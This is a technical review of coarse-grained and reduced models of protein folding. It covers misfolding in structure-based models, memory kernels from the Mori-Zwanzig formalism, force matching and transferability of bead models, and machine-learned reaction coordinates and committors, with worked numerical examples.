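| Error | Contacts that hold it together | Does a structure-based model form it? | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts form in the wrong order | Native | Yes, as a temporary trap | The folded structure |
| Chain threads a loop wrongly | Mostly native | Yes, as a trap that may last very long | The folded structure |
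| Similar domains swap strands | Native, but between domains | Only with a cross-domain rule | Which domains are alike, and how closely |
| Helices pack in shifted positions | Non-native | No | Which other pairs attract, and how strongly |
| A strand pairs with its twin | Non-native | No | The pairing pattern and its strength |
| Misfolded shape has lower energy than the folded one | Any | No | A different energy function |

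The most general repair adds weak attractions between water-avoiding residues that do not touch in the folded protein. *Energetic Frustrations in Protein Folding at Residue Resolution* (2014) calls the result a frustrated Gō-like model. The sequence shows which residues avoid water, so the modeler doesn't need to guess the misfolded structure but still has to choose the strength of the attractions. If they are too weak, the misfolded state does not appear, and if they are too strong, the chain gets stuck in traps that the real protein avoids.

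Another fix is to build the model around two known structures, with attractions for the contacts found in either. Hills and Brooks describe its use for proteins that change shape as they work, such as the muscle protein myosin. The model can show how a protein moves between the two structures, but it would still miss a third structure whose contacts are found in neither.

Other models use no target structure. *Inversion of the Balance between Hydrophobic and Hydrogen Bonding Interactions* (2011) uses one in which chains can either fold or join into fibres, depending on the strength of attraction between water-avoiding residues relative to hydrogen bonding. The researcher does not need to know the misfolded shape beforehand, but an error in that ratio can make a protein aggregate in the simulation when it should fold.

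## What is left over when most of the variables are dropped?

Structure-based models drop some of the forces between residues, whereas a collective variable keeps all the forces but drops most of the coordinates. The dropped atoms still affect the kept variable, making its motion depend on its past and adding a force that looks random. A system of two variables is enough to show how both effects arise.

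### Eliminating one variable of two

Suppose a system consists of two numbers, x and y, which change at every tick of a clock to

x′ = a x + b y

y′ = c x + d y

where a, b, c and d are constants. A researcher records only x and wants a rule for x alone. Write x_n for the value after n ticks. Applying the rule for y again and again gives

y_n = c(x_{n−1} + d x_{n−2} + d² x_{n−3} + … + d^{n−1} x_0) + d^n y_0

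and substituting this into the rule for x removes y:

x_{n+1} = a x_n + bc(x_{n−1} + d x_{n−2} + … + d^{n−1} x_0) + b d^n y_0

This equation is exact. The term a x_n depends on the present value of x, and the sum depends on its past values, because x affected y earlier and y still affects x now. The weight on a past value is multiplied by d for each further step back. The last term depends on y_0, which nobody recorded. If the researcher starts the system many times from the same x_0 but with different y_0, the results differ, so this term looks like noise although the system is deterministic.

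With d = 0.9, a value of x from ten steps further back still has 35% of the weight of the most recent one in the sum. With d = 0.1 it has one ten-billionth. When the memory is that short, x barely changes while the memory lasts, so we can replace all the past values by the present one. The weights 1 + d + d² + … add up to 1/(1 − d), which gives the memoryless rule

x_{n+1} ≈ [a + bc/(1 − d)] x_n

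To compare the two cases, we set a = 0.9 and choose bc so that the memoryless rule multiplies x by 0.95 at every tick in both (bc = 0.045 for d = 0.1 and 0.005 for d = 0.9). Both start from x = 1 and y = 0.

| | After 10 ticks | After 100 ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless rule | 0.599 | 0.0059 |
| Exact, d = 0.1 | 0.580 | 0.0075 |
| Exact, d = 0.9 | 0.448 | 0.0256 |

With d = 0.1, the memoryless rule's prediction is 3% off after 10 ticks. With d = 0.9, it is 34% too high after 10 ticks and less than a quarter of the true value after 100. No other constant multiplier would fix this, because x falls quickly at first and slowly later.

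### The general equation

Robert Zwanzig in 1961 and Hazime Mori in 1965 showed that the same elimination works for any number of variables. It isn't specific to molecules, and researchers have also applied it to deep neural networks. The main tool is a projection, which splits any quantity into a part that the kept variables can predict and a remainder. In Zwanzig's version, the predictable part is the average over all configurations with the same value of the kept variable s. In Mori's version, it is only the part proportional to s or to its velocity.

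Hudson and Li (2018), in *Coarse-graining of overdamped Langevin dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig formalism*, give the result for diffusing particles. It has the same three parts as the two-variable example: a force that depends on the present value of s, an integral over the past, and a fluctuating force from the dropped variables. For molecules, researchers usually write it as the generalized Langevin equation:

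m dv/dt = −dF/ds − ∫₀ᵗ K(t − t′) v(t′) dt′ + η(t)

Here v is the velocity of s, m its effective mass and F(s) the free energy. The memory kernel K gives the strength with which the velocity at an earlier time t′ still drags on s at time t. The noise η(t) is the force left over, and it satisfies

⟨η(t) η(0)⟩ = kT K(t)

where the brackets average over many starts. The noise and the drag are linked because the same atoms cause both. In the two-variable example, too, the memory weights and the noise both shrink by a factor of d per tick, because both come from y.

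If the dropped atoms relax instantly, K is a spike at time zero with area γ, and the integral becomes an ordinary drag, −γv. If inertia is also negligible, the result is Kramers' equation with D = kT/γ.

Eliminating the variables loses no information, so the exact equation is as hard to solve as the original motion of all the atoms. The difficulty is now in computing K and η. Computing K from its definition requires following the leftover force under an altered dynamics, in which the projection keeps removing whatever the kept variables could predict. In the two-variable example, this altered dynamics is just y shrinking by a factor of d with no input from x, but nobody can write it down for a protein in water.

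*Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics* (Tepper, Héry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the common form above is also a compromise between Mori's exact equation and Zwanzig's. Mori's kernel depends only on time, but the present force in his equation is that of a spring, with no barrier. Zwanzig's equation has the true free energy, but its kernel also depends on s and v. The common form combines Zwanzig's free energy with Mori's kernel. It is exact only if the effective mass is the same at every s, and assuming this is a poor approximation for proteins. The relation between noise and kernel is exact in Mori's equation but approximate when F has barriers.

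### When the memory can go

A memoryless equation is safe when the kept variables move much more slowly than the dropped ones, which then settle before s has moved appreciably, as y does when d = 0.1. The condition is stricter for barrier crossing. According to *Non-Markovian Configurational Diffusion and Reaction Coordinates for Protein Folding*, an early treatment by Plotkin and Wolynes, memory changes the folding rate when the time needed to cross the top of the barrier is comparable to the memory time. Because crossings are so short, memory may outlast them even when it is much shorter than the folding time.

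A hidden barrier severely violates this condition. In the earlier example of two overlapping states separated by 10 kT, the dropped variable is the state the molecule is in, which changes about 22,000 times more slowly than s. A molecule at s = 0.5 that came from s = 0.2 is almost certainly still in state A, and one that came from s = 0.8 is almost certainly in state B. Both have the same present value of s, so only their past distinguishes them. A long memory is therefore a sign that the coordinate leaves out a slow variable.

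Even a very short memory can matter. Hudson and Li studied a particle in two dimensions that stays near the floor of a winding valley. It moves quickly across the valley and slowly along x, so the time scales are well separated. The free energy along x is a simple bowl that doesn't reflect the windings. But the particle has to follow them, so it approaches the bottom much more slowly than the free energy alone would predict. For a valley along y = sin(10x), their approximate kernel implies that the windings slow the motion by a factor of 101 on the steepest stretches and 51 on average, but don't slow it at the bends. An instantaneous friction can replace this kernel only if it varies with x, and omitting the friction would make the relaxation about 51 times too fast.

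This variation also affects methods that compute committors by minimising the Dirichlet energy. Weare and Dinner note that when these methods use only selected atoms, the diffusion coefficient D does not follow from the force field, even if the memory is short. Such studies implicitly treat D as the same everywhere and in every direction, which is generally untrue.

### How long a folding protein remembers

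Researchers can estimate K from a recorded trajectory without simulating the altered dynamics. They multiply the generalized Langevin equation by the initial velocity and average over many starting times. This removes the noise term, which is uncorrelated with the initial velocity. Every remaining quantity except K is an average they can compute from the trajectory, so they can solve for K step by step, from short times to long ones.

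Roland Netz's group at the Free University of Berlin has done much of this work on proteins. Ayaz, Tepper and colleagues studied a chain of nine alanines that folds into a single helix in *Non-Markovian modeling of protein folding* (2021), using the lengths of its native hydrogen bonds as the coordinate. The friction took nanoseconds to decay, about as long as folding and unfolding took. Simulations of the generalized Langevin equation accurately reproduced the folding and unfolding times. Memoryless models could not reproduce both at once, even when the friction varied along the coordinate.

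Dalton, Ayaz and colleagues (2022), in *Fast protein folding is governed by memory-dependent friction*, analysed all-atom simulations by D. E. Shaw's group of eight fast-folding proteins with 10 to 80 residues, using the fraction of native contacts, Q, as the coordinate. For α3D, a designed three-helix protein that folds or unfolds every few tens of microseconds, the accumulated friction stopped growing only after about 10 microseconds. Across the set, memory times were at most comparable to the folding times but far longer than the barrier-crossing times, in some cases by a factor of 100. A protein therefore crosses the barrier while its motion in the previous state still affects it.

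They predicted 16 folding and unfolding times from the free-energy profiles and kernels alone, without fitting to the observed times. The table gives the typical error in the logarithm of the time and the corresponding factor of error in the time itself, assuming the logarithm is natural.

| Prediction uses | Error in the logarithm | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Free-energy profile only, after fitting a line | 1.98 | 7.2 |
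| Total friction only | 1.51 | 4.5 |
| Friction and free-energy profile, no memory | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Friction, free-energy profile and memory | 0.86 | 2.4 |

Including memory improved the predictions for most of the proteins, but not for chignolin, villin or protein G. More surprisingly, friction alone gave better predictions than the free-energy profile alone. Total friction grew roughly as the 2.8th power of the chain length, while barrier heights did not depend on length. Dalton and colleagues caution that these proteins were chosen because they fold fast, and that the simulations ran near the melting temperature, where barriers are only a few kT high. The exponential dependence on barrier height would probably matter much more for a 15 kT barrier.

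Folding was up to ten times faster than the memoryless prediction, because friction with memory takes time to build up. A molecule already moving at the barrier top can get across before the full drag acts on it. Much longer memory slows the crossing, because the slow dropped variables act like a spring that pulls the coordinate back to where it has recently been. Dalton and colleagues expect a speed-up when the memory time is between a hundredth of the diffusion time and ten times it, where the diffusion time is how long the coordinate would take to reach the barrier top on a flat profile. Above that range, the crossing time grows as the square of the memory time.

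Memory plays a smaller role in other measurements. *A Toolbox for Quantifying Memory in Dynamics Along Reaction Coordinates* (2021) compares a recorded trajectory with an artificial memoryless one built from the same free energy and diffusion coefficient. For one protein, it found memory lasting 10 to 100 nanoseconds. Folding took about 20 microseconds, at least 200 times longer, so the paper concludes that the folding itself was memoryless.

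Netz's group has since qualified its claim. Klimek, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical friction memory leads to subdiffusive configurational dynamics of fast-folding proteins*, studied three of the proteins and the alanine chain. They say the proteins' diffusion times are much longer than the memory times, so the speed-up is insignificant, and that memoryless models work on timescales longer than the longest memory time. At shorter times these models fail badly. In ordinary diffusion the mean squared displacement grows in proportion to time, but along these coordinates it grew as time to the power 0.4 to 0.5.

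They traced this slow spreading to the structure of the kernel. A sum of three decaying exponentials fitted each protein's kernel, and five fitted the alanine chain's. For protein G, each exponential lasted about 14 times as long as the one before and contributed about 5.1 times as much friction. From these ratios, their theory predicts a power of ln(14/5.1)/ln 14, or 0.38, and the simulation gave 0.40. An exponential kernel is the continuous version of the weights d^k, so each exponential amounts to one hidden variable like y. The group simulates the equation using these few invented variables in place of thousands of atoms.

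### A better coordinate or a better kernel

*Non-Markovian barrier crossing with two-time-scale memory* (2019) sets out two ways to deal with memory. Researchers can look for a coordinate with less memory, or keep the coordinate and model its memory.

Krivov (2010), in *Is Protein Folding Sub-Diffusive?*, argues for using a better coordinate. His trajectory of a structure-based model of λ-repressor contained about 100 folding events. A memoryless calculation along the number of native contacts predicted 1,200. After he optimised the coordinate by adjusting which pairs of residues count and at what distance, the same calculation predicted 168. Starting from the distance between two residues, he got 8,700 events before optimisation and 154 after. On both optimised coordinates, the motion at the barrier top became ordinary diffusion. So a poor coordinate has a low barrier, and memory makes up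 for it by slowing the motion.

However, the improvement was local. Motion inside the native basin still spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. When Krivov optimised the coordinate around a second barrier, motion there became diffusive, but motion at the main barrier became slow again. He argues that the basins have little effect on folding times. He also found a coordinate that was diffusive along its whole length for an all-atom model, though that model was also built around the folded structure.

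Q is the main counter-case. Best and colleagues found that it nearly passes the transition-path test on the Shaw simulations, and *Memory and Friction* (2024), a review from Netz's group, notes that people often take such a result as a sign of little memory. Yet the same simulations showed the long memory described above. *Non-Markovianity increases transition path probability* (2025) offers a reason. Memory raises the probability that the test measures, which can reach its ideal value when the memory is very long as well as when there is none, so a high score doesn't rule memory out. Dalton and colleagues also found substantial memory along the end-to-end distance, the overall size and the distance from the native structure. None of these coordinates is optimised, so the results do not refute Krivov, but they do show that the coordinates people actually use have memory.

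Sometimes no better coordinate is available. An experiment that stretches a single molecule records one distance, whether or not that distance is a good coordinate. In fast reactions such as proton transfer in water, the solvent moves on the same time scale as the reaction, so any coordinate that leaves out the solvent will probably have memory.

*Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories* (2025) combines the two approaches. It calls the kernel very difficult to compute in practice and improves the coordinate instead, using the recent past of the recorded variables as well as their present values. The two-variable example shows why this can work. Two successive values of x determine y, so

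x_{n+1} = (a + d) x_n + (bc − ad) x_{n−1}

which needs no y and only one step of history. The paper's target is the committor, and it reports accurate estimates for realistic folding simulations. A real protein has many hidden variables, so a short history can recover only some of them.

### Kernels that change along the way

Using a single kernel for all values of s assumes that friction is the same for a folded chain as for an unfolded one. Tepper and colleagues dropped this assumption for six proteins from the Shaw simulations, with Q as the coordinate. They used an exact equation whose mass and kernel both depend on Q, and solved for the kernel separately at each value of Q, averaging only over moments when the protein had that value. To make this workable, they assumed that Q stays near its starting value for as long as the velocity is correlated with its own starting value.

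Each kernel had a fast part lasting about 300 picoseconds and a slow part lasting between 1.4 and 54 nanoseconds, depending on the protein. The slow part contributed most of the friction and was largest near the folded state in every protein except λ-repressor. One would expect more friction there because a packed chain has to break and remake more contacts to move. The predicted folding and unfolding times agreed well with the simulations for most of the proteins. The older equation, with one kernel and one mass, had failed for the small protein Trp-cage. The new one did notably better for Trp-cage, villin and the WW domain, but slightly worse for λ-repressor.

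The predictions were almost as good when Tepper and colleagues let only the mass vary and kept one friction kernel for all values of Q, so the varying friction seems to have added little. Their memory times are also far shorter than the 10 microseconds over which α3D's friction built up in the earlier study. But the new calculation was numerically stable only for the first 4 to 40 nanoseconds, so it could not have followed memory lasting that long. The effect of memory on folding rates therefore remains unsettled, even among researchers analysing the same trajectories.

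*Position-dependent friction in protein folding from a GLE* (2026) derives an equation for runs that all start at one chosen value of the coordinate. The equation gives the kernel at that value without a trajectory that visits every state, so many short simulations could in principle replace one very long one. Salem, Tepper and colleagues tested it on existing trajectories. Friction was about three times as high in the folded state as in the unfolded state for villin, but only about 15% higher for the alanine chain, which has no helices to pack against one another. They have not yet simulated the new equation to see whether it predicts folding times.

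Short runs also limit what such a kernel can contain. In the earlier example of a drug leaving a protein, the runs were too short for the side chain to flip. A kernel taken from them would not include the flip, so the equation would describe a protein whose side chain never flips.

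## How far can a coarse-grained model be trusted outside the conditions it was fitted to?

A memory kernel reflects only the simulations it was derived from, at their temperature and density. The same is true of the forces in a coarse-grained model, which replaces groups of atoms with single particles called beads. A protein model might use one bead per residue and no water, as the structure-based models do, or as many as five beads per residue. Coarse-grained models run faster than atomistic simulations, partly because they can take longer time steps, but the forces between beads have to account for the effects of the missing atoms, which change with temperature, density and composition.

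### The potential of mean force

To build such a model, the researcher first chooses a map M, a rule that computes the bead positions R from the atomic positions r. The bead coordinates are collective variables like any others, except that there may be hundreds of them, and their free energy has the usual form:

W(R) = −kT ln ∫ δ(M(r) − R) exp(−u(r)/kT) dr

up to a constant, where u is the energy of the atoms. Researchers call W the potential of mean force, because its downhill slope gives the average force that the atoms exert on each bead. At equilibrium, beads that move under W visit every arrangement exactly as often as the atoms do. (They move at the wrong speed, though, because the dropped atoms also supplied friction and memory.)

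Nobody can compute this integral directly for a protein in water, so practical models approximate W. One common method is force matching. Lesniewski, DeLyser and Noid (2026), in *Progress toward a Better BOCS*, describe how it chooses the model's forces F to minimise the average of

|F(M(r)) − f(r)|²

where f(r) is the force on the beads in an atomistic simulation. Suppose that, for one arrangement of the beads, the hidden atoms push a bead with a force of +3 half the time and −1 the other half. The best single prediction is the average, +1, and it still leaves a mean squared error of 4. A model that predicts 0 has an error of 5, which is 4 plus the square of its distance from +1. The error always splits in this way into fixed noise and the squared distance from the average force, so no potential can have a lower error than W.

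This noise means that training takes a lot of computation. Park, Chennakesavalu and Rotskoff reduced the noise in *Scaling Transferable Coarse-graining with Mean Force Matching* (2026) by holding the beads still for 2 to 4 nanoseconds while the other atoms moved, and averaging the forces. A model trained on 2,000 of these averages predicted the average forces in unfamiliar proteins better than one trained on 750,000 single snapshots. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the averages may be biased, because some side chains rearrange too slowly to average out in that time.

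Other methods compare distributions instead of forces. Relative entropy minimisation adjusts the model to reduce

Σ p(R) ln[p(R)/p_model(R)]

where p(R) is the probability of a bead arrangement in the atomistic simulation and p_model(R) its probability in the model. If the true probabilities of two arrangements are 0.9 and 0.1, a model that gives 0.5 to each scores 0.37 and one that gives 0.85 and 0.15 scores 0.01. Iterative Boltzmann inversion uses only the distances between pairs of beads. After each trial simulation, the program adds

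kT ln[g(r)/g_target(r)]

to the pair potential, where g(r) measures how often the beads are a distance r apart. If they are at some distance twice as often as they should be, the potential there rises by 0.69 kT.

All these methods start from atomistic simulations. The original Martini model for lipids was instead fitted to measured partition coefficients, which describe how a substance divides between two liquids, such as oil and water. Jin, Pak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bottom-up Coarse-Graining* that such a fit does not check the microscopic details, so the model may have the wrong balance of energy and entropy.

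### One bead with a hidden site

A model is transferable if it still works under conditions other than those used to fit it. Representability is how many properties one model can reproduce at once, even under the original conditions. Both can fail with just a single bead.

Suppose the atoms behind the bead include a site with eleven possible states, one with energy 0 and ten with energy 2, in units where k = 1. At T = 1 their total weight is 1 + 10e^-2, or 2.35, so W is −ln 2.35, or −0.86. The site spends 58% of its time in the upper states, so its average energy is +1.15, and reading W as an energy would give the wrong sign. W is a free energy, U − TS, where U is the average energy and S is the entropy, 2.01. The beads move correctly under W, but you can't tell from W alone how much of it is energy.

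At T = 1.25 the total weight is 1 + 10e^-1.6 = 3.02, so W = −1.25 ln 3.02 = −1.38. A potential fitted at T = 1 is therefore off by about 0.5. The same error at every bead position would not matter, but suppose the bead has a second position, where the hidden site has a single state with energy −0.86. The two positions are equally likely at T = 1. At T = 1.25 the bead should spend 60% of its time in the first position, but the old potential still gives 50%.

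If we knew the entropy S, we could correct the potential, because W changes with temperature at a rate of −S. Starting from T = 1, this gives −0.86 − 0.25 × 2.01 = −1.36, which is 0.02 from the right value. But a fit at one temperature that uses only forces or structures does not provide S.

### Water as a single sphere

Johnson, Head-Gordon and Louis (2007), in *Representability problems for coarse-grained water potentials*, measured how large these errors can be. They simulated 1,728 molecules of a standard water model, then replaced each molecule with a sphere whose interactions depended only on distance. They adjusted the potential until the spheres had the same distribution of pair distances as the oxygen atoms. They fitted a new potential for each temperature and density, from 235 to 310 K and from 0.88 to 1.30 grams per cubic centimetre, so poor transferability could not explain any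 failure. They expected water to be a worst case because its molecules bond in particular directions, which a sphere cannot do.

The spheres had the right compressibility, which depends only on the pair distances, but the wrong pressure and internal energy. In some regions the calculated pressure even fell as the density rose. Louis (2010) reports in *No free lunch for effective potentials* that under some conditions the ratio of the pressure to that of an ideal gas was almost a hundred times too large.

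No other pair potential could have corrected the pressure without altering the structure, because only one pair potential, up to a constant, can produce a given distribution of pair distances, as Henderson proved in 1974.

If we approximate a fluid's three-particle forces with a pair potential, the potential that gives the right total energy differs from the one that gives the right structure. Matching the energy means dividing each triplet's energy among its three pairs, so each pair receives a third. Matching the structure means giving each pair the whole amount, because changing the distance between two particles with a third nearby changes the full triplet energy. For weak three-particle forces at low density, the two corrections therefore differ by a factor of three.

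The spheres did better on some trends. The original water model diffuses faster when compressed under certain conditions, and the spheres reproduced this at nearly the same densities. However, they diffused about ten times too fast, and they lost the effect when Johnson and colleagues used one potential at every density. The spheres did not reproduce water's density maximum, even with a separate potential for each condition.

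### How to correct the pressure and the energy

Lesniewski and colleagues note that W would be enough to reproduce every structural and thermodynamic property visible at the beads' resolution if researchers knew how it depended on temperature and density as well as on the bead positions. Part of the error comes from treating W as an ordinary energy that stays the same when the conditions change. The correct energy is the average of the atomic energy over all the atomic arrangements that are consistent with the bead positions, which is +1.15 in the example above. The pressure formula also has to include the direct effect of volume on W. Pair potentials add a separate error because W generally depends on many beads at once.

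Louis reports that including the density dependence of the pair potential in the pressure formula made the results for water far worse. He argues that this correction wrongly treats a fitted potential as a real energy of the system. Another group fitted the pressure and structure of water together and lost only some accuracy in the structure.

William Noid's group at Pennsylvania State University instead adds an energy that depends only on the total volume. This term exerts no force on any bead but contributes to the pressure, and models that include it can match the atomistic pressure over a wide range of conditions. The term cannot describe the surface of a liquid, where the density changes from place to place. For systems with such variation, the group uses potentials that depend on the density around each bead. Lesniewski and colleagues report that these potentials improved the structure,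 thermodynamic properties and transferability of bead models of water.

Gregory Voth's group emphasises the information lost when atoms are grouped into beads. Jin and colleagues call the mapping entropy, which measures this loss, one of the most central quantities for understanding transferability and representability. Researchers can put the atoms back using geometric rules and a short atomistic simulation, then calculate properties from them. Restoring the atoms is difficult because many atomic arrangements fit the same beads.

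Training under several conditions also helps. In *Coarse-Grained Modeling Using Neural Networks Trained on Structural Data* (2023), Ivanov, Posysoev and Lyubartsev trained a single-bead model on methanol–water mixtures at several concentrations, and the model also worked at other concentrations.

### Proteins the model has never seen

For proteins, the main hope is a model that transfers from one amino acid sequence to another. Structure-based models cannot do this because they are built around a known folded structure. Charron, Bonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating protein landscapes with a machine-learned transferable coarse-grained model*, used force matching to train a neural network that needs only the sequence. Their model represents each residue with five beads (four for glycine, which has no side-chain carbon) and leaves out water. A simple fixed energy function prevents overlaps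 and impossible bond lengths, and the network supplies the rest of the energy.

Charron and colleagues trained their network on atomistic simulations of 50 small protein domains in their folded states and about 1,200 pairs of very short peptides. They also included distorted structures to keep the network from predicting strong forces where there was no data. They then simulated proteins with at most 40% sequence similarity to anything in the training set.

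Four of these, chignolin, Trp-cage, villin and BBA, were small enough to compare with full atomistic folding simulations. The model folded and unfolded all four. The folded state was the most stable for the first three, but the model wrongly made BBA's folded state less stable than its unfolded state. In chignolin, the model also found a misfolded state with two misaligned tyrosines, which also appears in the atomistic simulations. In the designed protein α3D, it found a second way of packing the helices, similar to one seen in experiments on α3D's precursors. These results are strong evidence that the network had learned more than how to recognise folded structures, although the free-energy differences between states did not match exactly.

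Charron and colleagues also predicted how mutations change the stability of ubiquitin. The correlation with experiment was 0.63 and the average error was 1.25 kcal/mol, or about 2 kT, a factor of eight in the ratio of folded to unfolded molecules. The model runs several orders of magnitude faster than an atomistic simulation. However, it makes disordered proteins too compact and has no long-range electric forces, which may matter for large proteins and groups of proteins. It is also sensitive to changes in the fixed energy function, and the researchers do not expect it to work at other temperatures or pressures.

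Park and colleagues' 2026 comparison suggests that this success depends on the details of the model. They trained three kinds of network on 1,000 protein domains, with three beads per residue. None of the versions built on SchNet, the network design that Charron and colleagues had adapted, kept Trp-cage folded. The two studies used different beads and training data, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The other two designs, which were more elaborate, reproduced the main states of Trp-cage and gave BBA a folded state when trained on 100,000 averaged forces. Park and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative and say that networks of this kind are still too slow to offer a transformative speed-up over atomistic simulation.

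Protein complexes are even harder to model, because atomistic simulations rarely show the proteins binding and separating often enough to determine how strongly they bind. According to Liebl and Voth (2025), in *A Hybrid Bottom-Up and Data-Driven Machine Learning Approach for Accurate Coarse-Graining*, a model of a large complex can overfit its training data and fail to capture any information about binding strength. They therefore add a target binding strength to the relative entropy method.

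### Changing the temperature

Venturin and Clementi (2026), in *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins*, tested whether a coarse-grained model transfers between temperatures. They simulated the 10-residue protein chignolin for about 50 microseconds at each of five temperatures, then trained one-bead-per-residue models on the data from 320 K, from 380 K, or from both.

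The network trained at both temperatures takes the temperature as an input and outputs W. The entropy is minus the derivative of W with respect to temperature, and the average energy is W plus T times the entropy, so the three are always consistent. The network is trained to match the atomistic energies as well as the forces. The table shows the stability of the folded state in kcal/mol, and a positive number means most molecules are folded.

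| Model | 300 K | 320 K | 350 K | 380 K | 400 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomistic reference | 1.80 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| Trained at 320 K only | 2.55 | 2.49 | 0.70 | −0.63 | −1.52 |
| Trained at 380 K only | 3.04 | 2.78 | 2.10 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Trained at both, with temperature as an input | 2.34 | 2.13 | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Giving the coarse-grained model temperature as an input reduces its error at 400 K but does not eliminate it. About 78% of the molecules are folded at that temperature in the atomistic simulations, compared with 58% in the temperature-dependent model and 13% in the model trained at 320 K. Between 300 and 400 K, the folded state loses 0.8 kcal/mol of stability in the atomistic simulations, 2.1 in the temperature-dependent model and 4.1 in the model trained at 320 K. The reference values are uncertain by 0.2 to 0.8 kcal/mol, and the test went only 20 K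 beyond the training temperatures in either direction.

Venturin and Clementi also calculated the heat capacity, which a model that gives only W at one temperature cannot provide. Their first results were poor outside the training temperatures. The results became accurate after they added a correction based on the average atomistic energy at further temperatures, using only 250 snapshots for each. The correction needs no retraining, but it takes much of the answer from atomistic simulations at those temperatures, so the corrected results are weak evidence that the model can predict heat capacities by itself.

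None of these chignolin models described the region between the folded and unfolded states well, even at the temperatures used to train them. Force matching averages its error over the arrangements that the atoms visit, and these lie almost entirely in the valleys. An arrangement 5 kT above a valley floor counts for less than 1% as much as one at the bottom, so a large error there barely affects the average. But if the model's barrier is 3 kT too low, the exponential factor in the rate is 20 times too large. Park and colleagues found the same weakness near transition states. *Learning Structure, Energy, and Dynamics* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine learning for protein motion, lists accurate rates among the field's open problems.

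## Can machines find the coordinates, and can anyone explain what they found?

Force matching does badly at barriers because molecules spend little time there, and the same shortage of data affects neural networks that learn collective variables. To build one of these variables, a researcher lists many simple descriptors of the molecule, such as distances and angles, and trains a model to combine them into one or two numbers. The researcher doesn't have to guess which few descriptors matter, but still has to choose what the training should optimise. Zhu and colleagues divide the methods into those that rely on structures alone and those that rely on physics, meaning the slow motions or the committor.

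### What each method picks out

Suppose a protein has four motions. Its tail swings widely, and its position soon has little relation to its earlier one. A side chain flips very rarely, and the flip is unrelated to folding. A hinge closes as the protein crosses the folding barrier, and a contact locks into place only after the crossing. The table gives invented values for each motion. The correlation compares the motion with itself a fixed time later, called the lag. The separation is the squared distance between the folded and unfolded averages, divided by the sum of the variances within the two states.

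| Motion | Variance | Correlation after one lag | Separation of folded and unfolded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 25 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Side chain | 1 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1.25 | 0.78 | 8 |
| Late contact | 1.04 | 0.94 | 50 |

An autoencoder is a network with a narrow middle. The first half compresses a configuration into one or a few numbers, the second half rebuilds the configuration from them, and training minimises the squared error. If the network can keep only one motion, the error is the variance of the other three, so it keeps the motion that varies most, which is the tail, even though the largest motion need not be the slow one.

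Discriminant methods, such as DeepLDA and DeepTDA, look for the number that best separates configurations the researcher has labelled A or B. Here that number is the late contact. It is an excellent order parameter but a poor reaction coordinate, because it doesn't change until the crossing is over.

Time-lagged independent component analysis finds the combination of descriptors that correlates most strongly with itself after a lag time. DeepTICA does the same after a network has transformed the descriptors. In VAMPnets, a network gives each configuration partial membership in a few states, and training maximises a score for how well these memberships capture the slow relaxations. All three look for the slowest modes of the dynamics, so they pick out the side chain. A chance event can also look like a slow mode. If a side chain flips once, halfway through a 1,000-nanosecond trajectory, its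 correlation over a 1-nanosecond lag is 0.998, whether such flips typically happen once a microsecond or once a second.

A time-lagged autoencoder predicts the configuration one lag later instead of reconstructing the present one. Keeping a motion then lowers the error by the motion's variance times the square of its correlation over that lag, which is 2.25 for the tail and about 1 for the side chain. The autoencoder therefore still keeps the tail, because the variance factor favors large motions.

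The information bottleneck avoids this dependence on size. It measures mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, and maximises

I(s; future) − β I(s; present)

where s is the learned variable and β sets the price of keeping detail about the present. In the example, the tail gives about 0.07 bits about its own future, the side chain 0.99 bits, and knowing whether the protein is folded about 0.92 bits. The tail is now last, but the irrelevant side chain still comes first.

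These criteria give little reason to prefer the hinge to the late contact. Both show which state the protein is in, and they differ only during crossings, which make up a tiny share of the data. The committor does distinguish them, because its value changes during the crossing.

### A comparison on three proteins

Park, Seong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collective Variables from BioEmu with Time-Lagged Generation*, trained several of these methods on the same data for three small proteins, then used each learned variable to pull the protein towards a target state in water. The table shows how many of 16 pulling runs reached the target. The variational dynamics encoder is a probabilistic relative of the time-lagged autoencoder. The last row is the team's own method, which learns to compress the current configuration into one number that helps BioEmu, an existing generator of protein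 configurations, produce the configuration one lag later.

| Method | Chignolin | Trp-cage | BBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTICA | 37.5% | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Time-lagged autoencoder | 43.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Variational dynamics encoder | 43.8% | Did not separate the states | Did not separate the states |
| BioEmu-based variable | 100% | 31.2% | 93.8% |

Getting a protein to its target is easier than calculating its free energy correctly. For BBA, DeepTICA's estimate of the folding free energy was five times the reference value, and the spread between runs was almost as large as the estimate. The new method's estimate was still more than three times the reference value. The team defined the two states by splitting each learned variable's range in half, so the reference value depends on the method. For chignolin, the reference was about −3.7 with three of the variables and −17.2 with the variational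 dynamics encoder.

### Learning the committor from shooting

Machine-guided path sampling, which Hendrik Jung, Roberto Covino and colleagues published in 2023, trains a network on the outcomes of shooting runs. It works in a cycle:

1. Start from one path that joins A and B. It need not be realistic.
2. Train a network to predict the committor from all the shooting outcomes so far.
3. Use the network's estimates to choose new shooting points.
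4. Run the simulation forward and backward from each point, and record which state each run reached, even if the two runs don't form a crossing.
5. Add the outcomes to the data and return to step 2.

The network outputs the logit of the committor, z = ln(q/(1 − q)), which runs from minus infinity in A through 0 at q = 1/2 to plus infinity in B. A run that ends in B adds ln(1 + e^−z) to the training error, and a run that ends in A adds ln(1 + e^z). At z = 2, for example, a run that ends in B adds 0.13 and a run that ends in A adds 2.13. Minimising this error maximises the same likelihood that Peters and Trout used, with a network in place of their weighted sum.

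*A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* applied the method to retinal, the light-absorbing molecule of vision, as it twists about a double bond from cis to trans in the dark. The barrier is about 100 kilojoules per mole, or 40 kT at 300 K. If a barrier-free move took a picosecond, a crossing would occur about once every three days of simulated time, though each crossing lasts only 0.13 picoseconds on average. The cycle produced 32,727 paths without any biasing force, and 9.1% of them were crossings.

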